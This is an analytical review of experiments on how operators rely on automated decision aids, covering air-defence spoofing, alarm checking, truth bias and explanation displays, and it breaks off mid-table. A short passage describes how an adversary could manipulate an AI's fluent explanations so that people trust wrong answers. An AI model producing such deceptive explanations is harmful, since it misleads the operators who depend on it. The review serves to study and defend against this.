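Fields's scoring rules for the drone experiment let us work out when a check was worth the points it lost. Destroying a hostile aircraft earned 10 points, destroying a friendly one lost 100, and each request to AWACS lost 5. The operator also lost 1 point for every second a hostile aircraft spent in the outer no-fly zone and 3 for every second in the inner zone.

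Let *p* be the chance that an aircraft labelled "hostile" is friendly. Firing at once scores 10(1 − *p*) − 100*p* on average. Now suppose that a reply takes *t* seconds, during which a hostile aircraft costs *c* points a second. An operator who asks loses 5 points, then destroys the aircraft if it is hostile and spares it if it is friendly, for an average of −5 + (1 − *p*)(10 − *ct*). Asking gives the higher score when

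*p* > (5 + *ct*) / (100 + *ct*).

This assumes that AWACS is always right, that the operator follows its answer, that a hostile aircraft stays within reach during the wait, and that asking takes no attention away from other tracks. The last two columns of the table each relax one of these assumptions. In one, AWACS exposes only half of the false labels. In the other, AWACS is always right, but the operator loses 15 points elsewhere, for instance because another hostile aircraft spends five extra seconds in the inner zone while the operator writes the message.

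| When the operator asks | Asking pays if *p* is above | If AWACS exposes half of false labels | If asking costs 15 points elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the aircraft reaches a zone | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| With a 10-second wait in the outer zone | 14% | 25% | 27% |
| With a 10-second wait in the inner zone | 27% | 44% | 38% |

It was therefore best to ask early, before the aircraft reached a zone. Once it was in the inner zone, a check was worthwhile only if the operator was far more doubtful of the label, and a busy operator had to be more doubtful still. The operator could also hold fire without asking, but asking AWACS was better as long as the label was more likely to be right than wrong.

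The calculation also treats all points as equal, but operators may not have. Fields kept separate scores for offence and defence, and deducted points for a request from the offence score and points for killing a friendly crew from the defence score. A training slide appears to show 200 points for offence and 10,000 for defence. Operators who thought in proportions would have seen a request as losing them 2.5 percent of their offence score and a destroyed friendly aircraft as losing them 1 percent of their defence score, so they would have had little incentive to ask.

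### Was failing to ask a bias?

Operators had heard that the network's defenders were either 90 or 60 percent effective, and might have taken this to mean a 10 or 40 percent risk that a label was false. A 10 percent risk would justify asking before the aircraft reached a zone, but not after a ten-second wait in either zone. A 40 percent risk would justify asking in all but one case in the table. If so, operators who heard 60 percent should have asked much more often than those who heard 90. Fields found no clear difference, but his estimate was too uncertain to rule out a large one.

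But the figures described how well the defenders stopped attacks, and a successful attack need not falsify every label. If 40 percent of attacks succeed and each successful attack falsifies one "hostile" label in 20, the risk that any one label is false is only 2 percent. Asking would then never be worthwhile. Other information also gave operators less reason to ask. Operators were told in the briefing to treat even unknown aircraft as hostile, and pictures of the display in the training slides include a message that "network integrity" is 95 percent. Someone who took that to mean a 5 percent risk would have been exactly at the break-even point for an early check.

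The tracks that Fields falsified were more suspicious than most because they appeared about ten seconds after the warning of an attack. An operator who connected the two events might have estimated the risk of a false label at well above 5 percent. Fields did not ask operators for their estimates, so it is unclear which of the 20 who destroyed the friendly aircraft made a reasonable decision despite the bad outcome.

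*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, an ethics article, distinguishes weak automation bias, in which people follow a machine without consulting easily available evidence that contradicts it, from strong automation bias, in which they know of the contradicting evidence and follow the machine anyway. The article links the weak kind to negligence. The operators who fired without asking AWACS would fit the weak kind, if a message to a busy aircraft counts as easy access to evidence. Yet they could not have known that the evidence would contradict the label until they asked, and for some of them the burden of asking may have been too great. A better test of negligence is whether the operator had reason to think a check was worth the burden.

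Destroying a friendly aircraft has more serious consequences outside a simulation. If the penalty were 1,000 points instead of 100, asking would be worthwhile at a risk of 0.5 percent with no delay, 1.5 percent with a ten-second delay in the outer zone and 3.4 percent with the same delay in the inner zone. A real crew would therefore usually have good reason to check on much weaker suspicion than Fields's operators, unless the damage an attacker could do in those ten seconds rose in proportion.

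### People check even alarms that are probably false

Researchers can judge whether people check sensibly only if the participants know the odds. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) came close to this in four experiments with 256 students, reported in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*. Participants ran a simulated chemical plant. An alarm system classified each container of the product as faulty or not, and participants decided whether to send it for reworking while also doing sums to order chemicals.

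The alarm system caught 80 percent of the faulty containers and gave false alarms for 40 percent of the sound ones. The researchers varied how many containers were faulty so that alarms were right 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of the time, depending on the group. Participants first practised with feedback and then saw the system's actual record of hits, misses and false alarms. In three of the experiments, they could check an alarm by looking at the raw data, which were always correct.

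| Experiment | Alarms right 10% of the time | Right 30–50% | Right 70% | Right 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check available | Mostly ignored | Some people ignored nearly all, others responded to some | Mostly accepted | Mostly accepted |
| Check takes 8 seconds | Mostly checked | Mostly checked | More often checked than accepted | More often accepted than checked |
| Check takes 14 seconds | Mostly checked | Mostly checked | More often checked than accepted | Checked much less |
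| Check takes 8 seconds, plus a third task | Mostly ignored | More often checked than accepted or ignored | More often accepted than checked | More often accepted than checked |

A correct decision earned as many points as a wrong one lost, so participants who couldn't check the alarms would have done best to accept every alarm if more than half were true and ignore every alarm if less than half were true. Of the 35 people whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90 percent of them. Another 16 responded to some and ignored others, although they had no way of telling which were true. If 30 percent of alarms are true, someone who responds to 30 percent of them at random makes the correct decision 58 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for someone who ignores them all.

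The option to check nearly eliminated the cry-wolf effect. Among the 32 people whose alarms were right only 10 or 30 percent of the time, just two ignored more than half of the alarms in the second half of the experiment. With the option to check, people made better decisions when the alarms were less reliable. They responded correctly to 98 percent of alarms when 10 percent of the alarms were right, but to only 82 percent when 70 percent were right, because they checked the more reliable alarms less often.

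Manzey and colleagues described the frequent checking of false alarms as "over-checking", since it took time from the other task. Their figures suggest that the term fits at most the group whose alarms were right 10 percent of the time, and that even this group lost few points by checking. A correct decision earned 2 points, a wrong one lost 2, and each order of chemicals earned 1.5. Ignoring all 42 alarms in a block of 100 containers would have earned this group about 67 points, while what participants actually did earned about 81. The three groups with the least accurate alarms placed about 14 fewer orders per block than similar groups who had no option to check, a loss of about 21 points. If the 10 percent group lost as many orders as the other two, checking left it about 7 or 8 points worse off. By the same calculation, checking left the group whose alarms were right 30 percent of the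 time about 26 points better off.

Participants also seemed to treat equal risks differently. When alarms were right 10 percent of the time, people checked almost all of them. When alarms were right 90 percent of the time, people accepted most of them without checking, although accepting one of these was as likely to be an error as ignoring one of the others. Manzey and colleagues suggested that people mind ignoring a true alarm more than obeying a false one. In air defence, operators with this tendency would check a "hostile" label if they were inclined to dismiss it, but fire without checking if they were inclined to believe it.

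A simpler explanation for at least part of this difference is that people with the more accurate alarms may have had too little time to check. The researchers made alarms more accurate by making more containers faulty, which also produced more alarms. The 90 percent group had about 72 alarms per block and the 10 percent group had 42. At eight seconds each, checking every alarm would have taken the 90 percent group nearly ten minutes of a 13-minute block and the 10 percent group less than six. A fairer test would give both groups the same number of alarms.

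### Competing work matters more than a slower check

Lengthening the check from 8 to 14 seconds reduced checking only slightly. Adding a third task, in which participants exchanged the plant's coolant by opening and closing valves in the right order, reduced it much more. Participants then ignored most of the alarms that were right 10 percent of the time and accepted most of those that were right 70 percent of the time. They still checked many of the alarms in between, where a check was most valuable, so they seem to have rationed their checks fairly sensibly.

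They also checked less when there was no alarm. In one condition, about 7 percent of the containers that the system passed as sound were faulty. Participants with one other task checked about 40 percent of the passed containers, while those with two other tasks checked about 9 percent. An air-defence crew that behaved the same way would stop looking for errors among the tracks labelled "friendly", where a false label lets an attacker through.

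These results support the explanation Fields's operators gave, that they had been too busy to contact AWACS, and fit Daly's finding that busy people accepted more doubtful advice. They also suggest that a faster check would not much help a crew that had too many other things to do. However, the two changes were not equally strong. Six more seconds per check is a small delay, and a check that took two minutes might well have discouraged people from checking.

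The participants were students who risked a few euros, and their check was always accurate. A real operator who looks at raw radar data may remain unsure, so the same effort is less worthwhile. Both kinds of error also carried equal penalties, which makes some of the resulting advice unsuitable for weapons. Manzey and colleagues suggested that where nobody can check an alarm and alarms are right more than half the time, designers could just as well automate the response, because people will accept the alarms anyway. That makes sense for reworking a container, but firing a missile requires much more certainty.

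Wiczorek and Manzey, in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, noted that ignoring ordinary alarms endangers safety, but checking every one means getting less done. They tested likelihood alarms, which indicate how probable a problem is rather than just switching on or off. According to Manzey and colleagues, such alarms significantly improved people's decisions when they had nothing to check against. Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey, in *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, then combined likelihood alarms with an option to check and varied how demanding the check was. In principle, the combination should help busy operators most, since they could save their few checks for the doubtful cases.

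### When checking is easier than undoing a mistake

Operators may check most of what a machine tells them when checking takes little effort and accepting the information unchecked is risky. In *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments* (Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues, 2023), 28 people supervised four or eight simulated drones searching for survivors of a tornado in Houston. Only five had experience as a drone pilot or sensor operator. The system regularly suggested sets of two to four flight paths. Some were good, and others led out of the search area or through smoke that could damage the drone. Participants could click on each suggestion to see the path on a map, or accept or reject the whole set without viewing the paths.

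Participants looked at 81 percent of the 841 sets of suggestions before deciding. They rejected 96 sets unread, accepted only 23 unread, and ignored about 4 percent. After looking, they accepted nearly three times as many good paths as poor ones on average, so checking helped them tell the two apart.

Hartzler and colleagues treated acceptance without looking as a sign of high trust, looking as a sign of moderately low trust, and rejection without looking as a sign of very low trust. Participants also rated their trust from 1 to 5 during the missions, and they accepted more suggestions without looking when their latest rating was high. The link was statistically significant but weak. The test also exaggerates the strength of the evidence, because it treated 749 decisions by 28 people as if each had come from a different person.

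The design gave participants good reason to look at a set of paths before accepting it, whatever their level of trust, because the system picked a path at random if they accepted the set unread. They lost little by rejecting a set unread, since they could steer the drones themselves. That may be why blind rejection was four times as common as blind acceptance. An air-defence operator can't reject a label as safely, because it might belong to a real attacker.

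Checking had a hidden drawback, because the suggested path could go out of date while the participant decided. The system planned each path from the drone's position when it made the suggestion, and did not update it as the drone flew on. A participant who took a long time to decide and then accepted sent the drone back to where it had been. Advice about a moving aircraft can go out of date in a similar way, so even a correct answer may be of little use if it arrives late.

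Doubling both the number of drones and the size of the search area made no significant difference to how people responded to suggestions. This seems to conflict with the chemical plant experiments, but the extra drones added little to the workload, which participants rated at about 51 out of 100 with four drones and 57 with eight. Hartzler and colleagues thought people looked so often because the workload was low.

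### Suspicion can come before the check

People may also check after they have already noticed a problem. In *Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias*, Parasuraman, de Visser and colleagues (2012) gave 100 young adults a version of Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman's command task, in which participants match friendly units to enemy ones on a map. They had ten seconds for each decision. A computer recommended a pairing, and an "Information" button showed the distances between the recommended units and headquarters. Participants knew that the advice was highly but not perfectly reliable.

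The participants made 50 decisions alone, 50 with advice that was always right, and 200 with advice that was right 80 percent of the time. The researchers had chosen them from a pool of 795 people to form two groups of 50 with different variants of a gene. The gene affects an enzyme that converts dopamine into norepinephrine, another chemical messenger in the brain.

| Share of correct decisions | Low-enzyme group | High-enzyme group |
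|---|---|---|
| Without advice | 83.9% | 82.5% |
| Advice always right | 94.0% | 93.6% |
| Advice right 80% of the time: when it was right | 90.8% | 90.6% |
| Advice right 80% of the time: when it was wrong | 86.5% | 75.4% |

Participants almost never pressed the button while the advice was always right. When the advice was less reliable, both groups still rarely checked correct advice, but the low-enzyme group checked wrong advice more than twice as often as the high-enzyme group.

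People checked wrong advice more often than right advice, so they must have had some idea which was which. They could see the units on the map, so they probably noticed that a recommendation looked odd and then pressed the button to make sure. If so, the low-enzyme group's extra checks were partly a result of spotting errors and only partly a cause, and making everyone press the button might not have made the other group as accurate.

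Participants also did not accept the computer's advice blindly. Even the high-enzyme group rejected most of the wrong advice and chose correctly three times out of four. With advice that was right 80 percent of the time, both groups did better than they had alone and better than they would have by always following the computer. However, everyone made the unaided decisions first, so they had already practised before they received advice.

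The genetic result is weak evidence. The groups' rates of checking wrong advice differed by nearly two standard deviations, whereas single common gene variants usually explain only a tiny part of the differences in people's behaviour. An effect that large in one sample of 100 is more likely to shrink than to hold up when the study is repeated. The paper also contains statistical errors. For example, it reports the groups' difference in overall accuracy as non-significant, although the figure it gives corresponds to a p-value just below .05. Parasuraman and colleagues asked for replication in larger samples before anyone used such findings to select operators. They thought the gene might act through working memory, the ability to hold and update information in mind, but had not measured it in these participants.

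Experience also influences what people check. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 people on a simulated plant with a system that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. Some saw the system miss faults during training, while the others were only told that it might fail. Those who had seen misses became more careful about faults the system might not report and overlooked fewer of them. They were no more careful about its diagnoses, and followed wrong ones just as often.

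## How does the possibility of enemy tampering change reliance?

Most of the errors in the experiments so far came from imperfect machines, such as detectors with low thresholds, software that misread a picture, and a drone that fell out of formation. An enemy who gets into a command-and-control system can also produce errors, but chooses which ones and when. People rely less on a system when told that an enemy has attacked it. They are much worse at noticing false data on their own, and efforts to make them more alert can also make them doubt true data.

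### Tampering is not an ordinary fault

Suppose a system labels 1,000 tracks a day and gets 1 percent of them wrong at random. If ten of the tracks are critical, the chance that at least one of those ten has a false label is only about 10 percent. An enemy who can falsify just one label will pick one of the ten. The system's accuracy then falls from 99 to 98.9 percent, which nobody would notice, and an operator who relies on the system's record will be 99 percent sure of the false label.

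A good record is also weaker evidence against an attack than against a fault. If 300 labels in a row turn out to be right, the error rate is probably below 1 percent, provided that every label has the same chance of being wrong. An enemy can break that condition by waiting to attack, so the 300 correct labels may show only that the enemy has not acted yet.

Falsified data can look normal. *The Effect of Contextual-Based Training on Artifact-Based Deception Detection* (Autrey, 2001), a thesis by another Air Force captain whom Biros supervised, quotes Air Force doctrine that an information attack can alter information "without necessarily changing visibly the physical entity within which it resides". Autrey pointed out that firewalls and intrusion detectors control access to a network but do not examine what the data mean. The person at the console may therefore be the only one who can notice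 that a "hostile" label makes no sense.

According to the same doctrine, false information can help an attacker either by leading commanders to make bad decisions or by destroying their confidence in their own systems. A crew that responds to possible tampering by distrusting everything avoids over-reliance but may give the enemy the under-reliance it wanted.

### How operators judge whether a system is trustworthy

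Researchers at the State University of New York at Buffalo began studying this problem for the Air Force in 1996. *Studies and Analyses of Vulnerabilities in Aided Adversarial Decision Making* (Llinas, Drury and colleagues, 1998) examined military decisions made with computer aids that an enemy may try to corrupt. Its example was a data fusion system, which combines readings from many sensors into an estimate of what is present and how threatening it is. Fusion can make tampering harder to spot, because an operator who sees only the combined estimate cannot tell which reading was false.

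The group proposed a "lens model" of trust, which Daly describes in his thesis. Operators cannot observe a system's trustworthiness directly, so they infer it from cues (the "lens"), such as whether the system behaves predictably and whether they understand what it is doing. Cues differ in how closely they are connected with the system's real trustworthiness and in how much they influence the operator's trust. Trust is well calibrated when the cues that influence the operator most are also the most informative.

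In the simplest mathematical form of a lens model, the correlation between trust and real trustworthiness is

*r* = *E* × *G* × *S*,

where *E* is how well the cues predict trustworthiness, *G* is how closely the operator's weighting of the cues matches the best weighting, and *S* is how consistently the operator applies that weighting. If *E* is .8, *G* is .95 and *S* is .9, the correlation is .68. Now suppose an enemy makes false data look almost as sound as true data, so that *E* falls to .1. The correlation drops to about .09, even though the operator is judging as carefully as before. Perfect weighting and perfect consistency could raise it only to .1.

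Operators under information attack may need different cues more than better judgement. In *Disruptions, Interruptions and Information Attack*, Endsley and Jones developed a model of how attacks disrupt people's understanding of a situation, and considered which cues might reveal an attack. They applied the model to ground controllers and intelligence staff as well as aircrew.

The Buffalo group then developed the Jian, Bisantz and Drury trust questionnaire and used it in an experiment that compared sabotage, a hardware or software failure, and a failure with no stated cause. The researchers measured how well people made decisions and which information they chose to use.

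Daly concluded from the results that information warfare may reduce both trust in a system and use of it by making its information seem less reliable. Fields went further, citing the group's work as suggesting that the threat of attack is one of the most significant influences on decisions in command and control. The abstract of the group's conference paper, *Assessment of operator trust in and utilization of automated decision aids* (2000), is more cautious, reporting only "some support" for the factors in the group's theory. None of these accounts gives the size of the effect, so the experiment is better evidence that the cause of a failure can matter than that its effect is large.

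Operators have good reason to care about the cause of an error, because it can change how much they should trust the system afterwards. Suppose an operator thinks there is a 2 percent chance that an enemy has got into the system. Suppose also that an intruder would falsify one "hostile" label in ten, while ordinary faults make one in 200 wrong. If the operator then finds a false "hostile" label, the chance of an intruder rises to 29 percent by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence. The chance that the next "hostile" label is false rises from 0.7 to 3.3 percent. If engineers trace the error to an ordinary fault, that risk falls back below 1 percent, but if they trace it to an intruder, it rises to about 10 percent.

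### Truth bias

People tend to believe what others tell them. McCornack and Parks, who introduced the term "truth bias" to deception research in 1986, studied how this tendency grows in close relationships. As couples got to know each other, they became more confident that they could tell when their partner was lying. This confidence led them to presume their partner was honest, and they became worse at detecting lies.

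In 1998, Biros extended this idea from people to information systems, in what Fields calls the "artifact truth bias" model. In this model, a person who trusts a system presumes that its output is true and does not look for signs of deception. According to Autrey, participants in Biros's study were trusting and easily deceived. Those with more experience detected more of the deception, as did those whom the situation had made suspicious, but training made no significant difference. Suspicion also made people less productive.

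Truth bias resembles automation bias, but it does not depend on neglecting other evidence, so an officer can believe a label too readily even with nothing to check it against.

The comparison with couples is limited because a lying partner may look nervous or contradict an earlier story, while an operator reading a false label on a screen can't see or hear the liar. The liar is also an outsider who has got into a channel that the operator has good reason to trust. Believing that channel is usually sensible, because if 99 percent of its messages are true, someone who believes them all will be right 99 percent of the time. It becomes a bias when people ignore specific reasons for doubt. In *Decision-Making Amid Information-Based Threats in Sociotechnical Systems*, a review of research on false and misleading information, Allred, Richardson and colleagues (2025) report that people tend to do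 this.

They also cite evidence that truth bias is about as strong whether or not people are under mental strain. That fits Daly's result, in which busy participants accepted doubtful recommendations more often but didn't trust them more. Workload may have changed what participants did about their doubts without making them more gullible.

Autrey cites a 1995 study by Moray, Hiskes, Lee and Muir in which operators doubted themselves the first time a system proved unreliable and blamed the system only after repeated errors. An enemy who needs to falsify only one label could therefore succeed before the operator suspects the system.

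### Do warnings and training help people find false data?

*Inside the Fence* (Biros, George and Zmud, 2005) describes a field experiment on ways of alerting people to manipulated data at work. Traditional classroom training had no effect. Warnings that the data might be poor helped people find more of the errors. Warnings combined with "just-in-time" training, given shortly before people need it, also improved detection, but people then raised more false alarms. The best detectors found only 25 percent of the manipulated data.

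People who found more of the false data were more accurate in their tasks but took longer on each problem. People who raised more false alarms were less accurate.

Operators who find more false data after a warning about tampering may simply be readier to call data false, rather than better at telling false from true. Suppose a warning raises the share of false labels that an operator doubts from 10 to 25 percent, and the share of true labels from 2 to 7 percent. In the standard statistical model of detection, an operator could produce both pairs of figures with almost the same ability to tell false labels from true ones. If 20 of 1,000 labels are false, the operator catches three more false labels after the warning but also doubts 49 more true ones.

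That exchange may well be worthwhile if each doubt leads the operator to make a ten-second check, but not if each one leads the operator to let an aircraft through. Training people to spot lies in conversation can have the same drawback, making them quicker to suspect a lie without improving their accuracy.

Autrey tested training in a setting much closer to air defence. Thirty-two people, mostly officers studying at the Air Force Institute of Technology, defended airspace in a version of Fields's missile simulation. They compared the symbols on their displays with messages from radars and a computer network, and pressed a button to report any discrepancy. All knew that an enemy might manipulate the information. Each person did two 20-minute simulations, and about half the tracks in each had a discrepancy.

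Between the two simulations, Autrey trained three of the four groups. One learned to look for messages that contradicted each other (the "quality" of information), one to look for missing or extra messages (its "quantity"), and one to look for both.

| Training | Discrepancies reported before | Discrepancies reported after |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 7.6% | 7.6% |
| Quantity | 19.5% | 28.0% |
| Both | 21.6% | 17.3% |
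| None | 15.6% | 23.2% |

On average, people reported only about three discrepancies in each simulation, out of 21 in the first and 16 in the second. After the training, the quality group reported significantly fewer than the quantity group. Autrey suggested that contradictions might be harder to spot than missing messages, and that the training might have added to the quality group's mental workload. But the quality group had reported the fewest discrepancies before any training, and its score did not change. The quantity group improved by 8.5 percentage points, barely more than the 7.6 points the untrained group gained.

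The experiment does not show that such training is useless. With seven to nine people in a group, Autrey could easily have missed a benefit of ten points or more. Participants also correctly answered only about half of the questions about the training, so many had not understood it.

Low reporting rates don't prove that the false data fooled people, either. The reporting button gave no response, and some participants stopped pressing it because they thought it was broken. Others identified hostile aircraft by watching their score, which dropped by a point for every second that a hostile aircraft spent in the protected airspace. The score was an independent source of information that the simulated enemy had not corrupted, and a real crew would not have it.

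### Why did a briefing reduce reliance when spoofing had no clear effect?

Fields falsified tracks during the task, Daly told participants beforehand that an enemy had attacked their system, and the Buffalo group varied the cause of failure. Each study changed something different, which may be why their results seem to conflict.

| | Fields: spoofed tracks | Daly: briefing | Buffalo group: cause of failure |
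|---|---|---|---|
| **Difference between groups** | Some saw false labels and others did not | Some heard that an enemy had attacked the system and others did not | Sabotage, hardware or software failure, or no stated cause |
| **Same for everyone** | A warning of a network attack | Recommendations that nobody had altered | An aid that might fail |
| **Result** | No clear effect on checking or confidence | Trust and acceptance both fell | Some evidence of an effect on trust and use |

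Daly's result is therefore about a warning, while Fields's is about false data. Fields also gave a warning, which may have reduced reliance in all his groups without affecting his comparison.

False data should not reduce reliance until somebody notices them, because a convincing false label gives an operator no more reason for doubt than a true one. If Fields's participants relied on the system as much as before, that may mean only that the deception worked. It would be surprising if people who knew they had seen a false label did not change their reliance, but his experiments measured this poorly.

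Daly's briefing also gave people a clearer reason for doubt. It said the recommendations were the target and had become less reliable, whereas Fields's drone operators could reasonably take their warning to mean that the danger had passed. Daly's participants also read their briefing before they started, while Fields's operators got their warning during a busy simulation.

People can rely less on a system only if they have something else to rely on. Daly's participants could direct the aircraft themselves, but Fields's missile officers could only hold fire or give a lower confidence rating.

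These differences all occurred together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. A better experiment would warn half of the participants and falsify tracks for half of each group, then record which true and false labels people accepted. If the warning made them reject both kinds equally often, it would have made them more cautious but no better at detecting deception.

Daly's result also suggests that an enemy could do damage without altering any data. Just hearing about an attack roughly halved the share of recommendations accepted by people with a light workload. A convincing rumour could have the same effect on a real crew. The harm would depend on how well the crew could manage without the system.

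### When the altered advice comes from AI

Researchers have studied how to attack and defend AI models much more than they have studied the people who use the models' output. *Position* (2025), which analyses research on attacks and defences from 2021 to 2025, argues that researchers have too rarely considered how an attacker might exploit human habits of judgement. It also points out that people can prevent harm, as when someone supervising a self-driving car notices it behaving oddly and takes over. Testing the model alone cannot show how often people would step in or go along with the mistake.

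Allred and colleagues found a similar gap in research on false information. Most experiments ask people whether a statement, often a news headline, is true, but do not test what they do afterward. People can act against their beliefs. In one study, they deliberately shared 16 percent of the headlines they had identified as false. An operator might likewise doubt a label and still act on it, as some of Daly's busy participants seem to have done.

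The review does support some of the earlier findings. Warnings and scepticism reduce the influence of false information, and people judge headlines better when they think for longer, though an air-defence crew may not have that time. False information can also keep affecting people's judgement after a correction. If the same is true at a console, a friendly aircraft briefly labelled "hostile" might still seem threatening after the system removes the label. The headline experiments cannot show whether trained crews would react this way.

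An adversary may be able to mislead operators by manipulating the AI's explanations without altering its answers. Many AI systems now explain their advice in fluent language, and by early 2026 researchers had found that manipulated explanations could lead people to keep trusting wrong answers, even when the underlying model was sound. In the lens model, an explanation is another cue to trustworthiness. It is useful only if good explanations accompany right answers more often than wrong ones, and an attacker who can write persuasive explanations for wrong answers removes that connection.

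*Humans and AI Based Communication and Reasoning in Complex Adversarial Domains* (Llinas, 2025) explores "credition", the process of believing, and its part in communication between people and AI. The paper is theoretical, so it does not show how often a military operator would accept AI advice that an enemy had altered.

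## Can displays and training help operators accept the right information?

A display or training course can make operators trust a system more without helping them use it better. The display or training succeeds if operators accept more of the system's correct reports and fewer of its wrong ones. Displays that explain a system's advice have tended to make people accept more of the correct advice without making them reject more of the wrong advice. Training that exposes people to a system's failures has helped them catch more errors, but mainly errors of the kind they have already seen.

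Counting correct decisions can also mislead. Suppose a system produces 75 correct labels and 25 wrong ones, and an operator accepts 60 of the correct labels and 10 of the wrong ones. The 60 correct acceptances and 15 correct rejections add up to 75 correct decisions. If the operator simply becomes more willing to agree, and accepts 68 correct labels and 13 wrong ones, the number of correct decisions rises to 80. But the operator also accepts three more wrong labels, and if those labels identify friendly aircraft as hostile, three more friendly aircraft are in danger.

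In *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026) also argued that designers should aim for calibrated trust rather than as much trust as possible. They examined six studies of AI advice, which are too few to represent the whole field. Most of the studies measured what people thought of the AI, and few measured whether people relied on it less after it made mistakes. In the one study that deliberately introduced errors, trust fell but people still relied on the AI too much.

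### Showing how the system reached its advice

Designers use "transparency" to mean information about how a system reached its advice. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), 131 students each made 200 decisions about which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on a mission. They had to compare the vehicles' travel time, fuel use and risk of discovery, and allow for conditions such as rain. A program recommended one vehicle and was right 75 percent of the time. The students had 25 seconds to accept its choice or pick the other vehicle.

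For half the decisions, the display showed only how much weight the program gave to each of the three qualities. For the other half, it also showed bar charts of the scores the program had calculated and the conditions it had included. The program's errors came from leaving out a condition or miscalculating its effect, so a careful reader of the charts could find them. If the program had left out rain, for example, the rain symbol was missing from the chart.

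About half of the students also saw a message that the program was "highly" or "somewhat" confident in its advice. They had learned in training that "highly" meant 90 percent confident and "somewhat" meant 60 percent.

| | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler display | 86% | 28% |
| Display with charts | 91% | 27% |
| Without confidence messages | 88% | 27% |
| With confidence messages | 89% | 28% |
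| When "somewhat confident" | 87% | 26% |
| When "highly confident" | 91% | 36% |

With the charts, students accepted more correct advice but about as much wrong advice as before. They also took about a second less to reach a correct decision, reported a slightly lower workload and trusted the program a little more.

The charts made students better at telling correct advice from wrong advice, but also more willing to agree with advice in general. Under the standard statistical model of detection, if students had improved as much without becoming more willing to agree, their acceptance of wrong advice would have fallen by about five percentage points.

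In 20 practice trials without advice, students chose the better vehicle about 83 percent of the time. They did no better with advice and the simpler display, but with the charts they were right about 86 percent of the time. The advice may have been of little use until students could see the reasons for it, although they also had more practice by then.

Finding an error still took effort, which is probably why students did not catch more of them. They had to compare the charts with the map and notice that something was missing, which is hard for the same reason that people overlook a detector's misses. They may also have looked less closely when they expected the advice to be right. In an earlier experiment that Tatasciore and Loft ran with Gegoff and Bowden, participants learned beforehand how reliable the program was. Transparency helped them reject wrong advice when the program was less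 reliable, but not when it was highly reliable. An air-defence crew is more likely to be working with a highly reliable system.

Transparency can do harm. In an experiment by Bhaskara and others (2021), cited by Tatasciore and colleagues, people with more information about the program's reasoning accepted more wrong advice and were worse at telling it from correct advice.

### When do confidence displays help?

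The students accepted more of the program's advice, both right and wrong, when its confidence message read "highly confident", and rejected more of both when it read "somewhat confident". The gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

The messages could have helped only slightly, because even the "somewhat confident" advice was right more often than not. By the same statistical model, a typical student who used the messages perfectly would have made only one or two more correct decisions per hundred. The experiment could easily have missed an improvement that small.

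McGuirl and Sarter (2006) had more success with pilots deciding how to respond to ice on their aircraft. Pilots who saw the system's current confidence were less prone to automation bias than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. As Tatasciore and colleagues point out, the advice in that experiment was right 89 percent of the time when confidence was high, but only 25 percent of the time when it was low. If both levels were equally common and there were only two options, accepting high-confidence advice and rejecting the rest would be right 82 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for accepting everything. In the vehicle experiment, the same rule would have been right 65 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for accepting everything.

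Some of McGuirl and Sarter's pilots did use this rule, so they rejected low-confidence advice even when it was right.

Workload may also affect whether confidence information helps. Wiczorek and Manzey tested likelihood alarms, which indicate how probable a problem is, and found that they helped people who were also doing another task. The students choosing vehicles had only one task and more time to examine each recommendation. Bartlett and McCarley also found no benefit from confidence information, whether given as a percentage or a ratio, when people's only task was to judge whether blue or orange dots were more common in a picture. Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that busy people may depend more on confidence information because they have less time to check.

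But a busy operator who checked only the low-confidence labels would miss any wrong label that the system showed with high confidence. Convincing spoofed data could produce such a label.

### Explanations from AI

AI systems can now explain their advice in ordinary language, which is easier to read than a chart. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) describes an experiment in which people saw an AI's overall advice alone or with separate advice based on each type of data, a written explanation, or both. People relied on the AI appropriately in 61.8 percent of decisions with neither addition, 63.1 percent with the separate advice, 63.9 percent with the explanation and 66.9 percent with both.

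The improvement came from people agreeing with the AI more often in general, as the operator did in the example at the start of this section. They had not become better at telling correct advice from wrong advice. The published figures imply that the AI was right 75 percent of the time, and that people rejected about 28 percent of its correct advice and 39 percent of its wrong advice. They would have done better by accepting all of it, so anything that made them agree more often improved their results. The same change in an air-defence crew could lead to friendly deaths.

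Expertise may give limited protection against wrong AI suggestions. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and other people recruited online made teaching decisions with help from an AI. When its suggestion was wrong and came without an explanation, the tutors made the wrong choice 66 percent of the time and the others 76 percent. When the AI gave written reasoning, the difference between the groups was no longer significant. People given wrong suggestions chose wrongly more often than people given none, whether the suggestions came as labels, written reasoning or highlighted text.

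Neither experiment involved a military task, but the vehicle experiment was closer to one because Tatasciore and colleagues consulted Australian Defence on the design of its displays. In that experiment too, more information increased agreement.

A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that the most effective designs encourage people to engage critically with advice and verify it independently. One such design asks for the operator's own answer before showing the machine's. However, this takes extra time. Dzindolet and colleagues' experiments with a camouflage detector also suggest that people who answer first may then give the machine's answer too little weight.

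### A checklist for decision aids

Armed forces also need a way to judge a decision aid before they give it to operators. The Multisource AI Scorecard Table (MAST) adapts the standards that US intelligence agencies use to judge analysts' reports. An evaluator scores a system from 1 to 4 on each of nine criteria, including how well it identifies its sources, expresses uncertainty and assesses alternatives.

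Salehi, Ba and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Trustworthiness of AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems*, tested whether the scores corresponded to users' trust. For each of two systems, they built one version designed to score well and one designed to score badly. The first system judged whether two photographs showed the same person. Its better version added features such as the AI's confidence and a page of further details. Seventy-three airport security officers used each version.

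| Face-matching system | Better version | Worse version |
|---|---|---|
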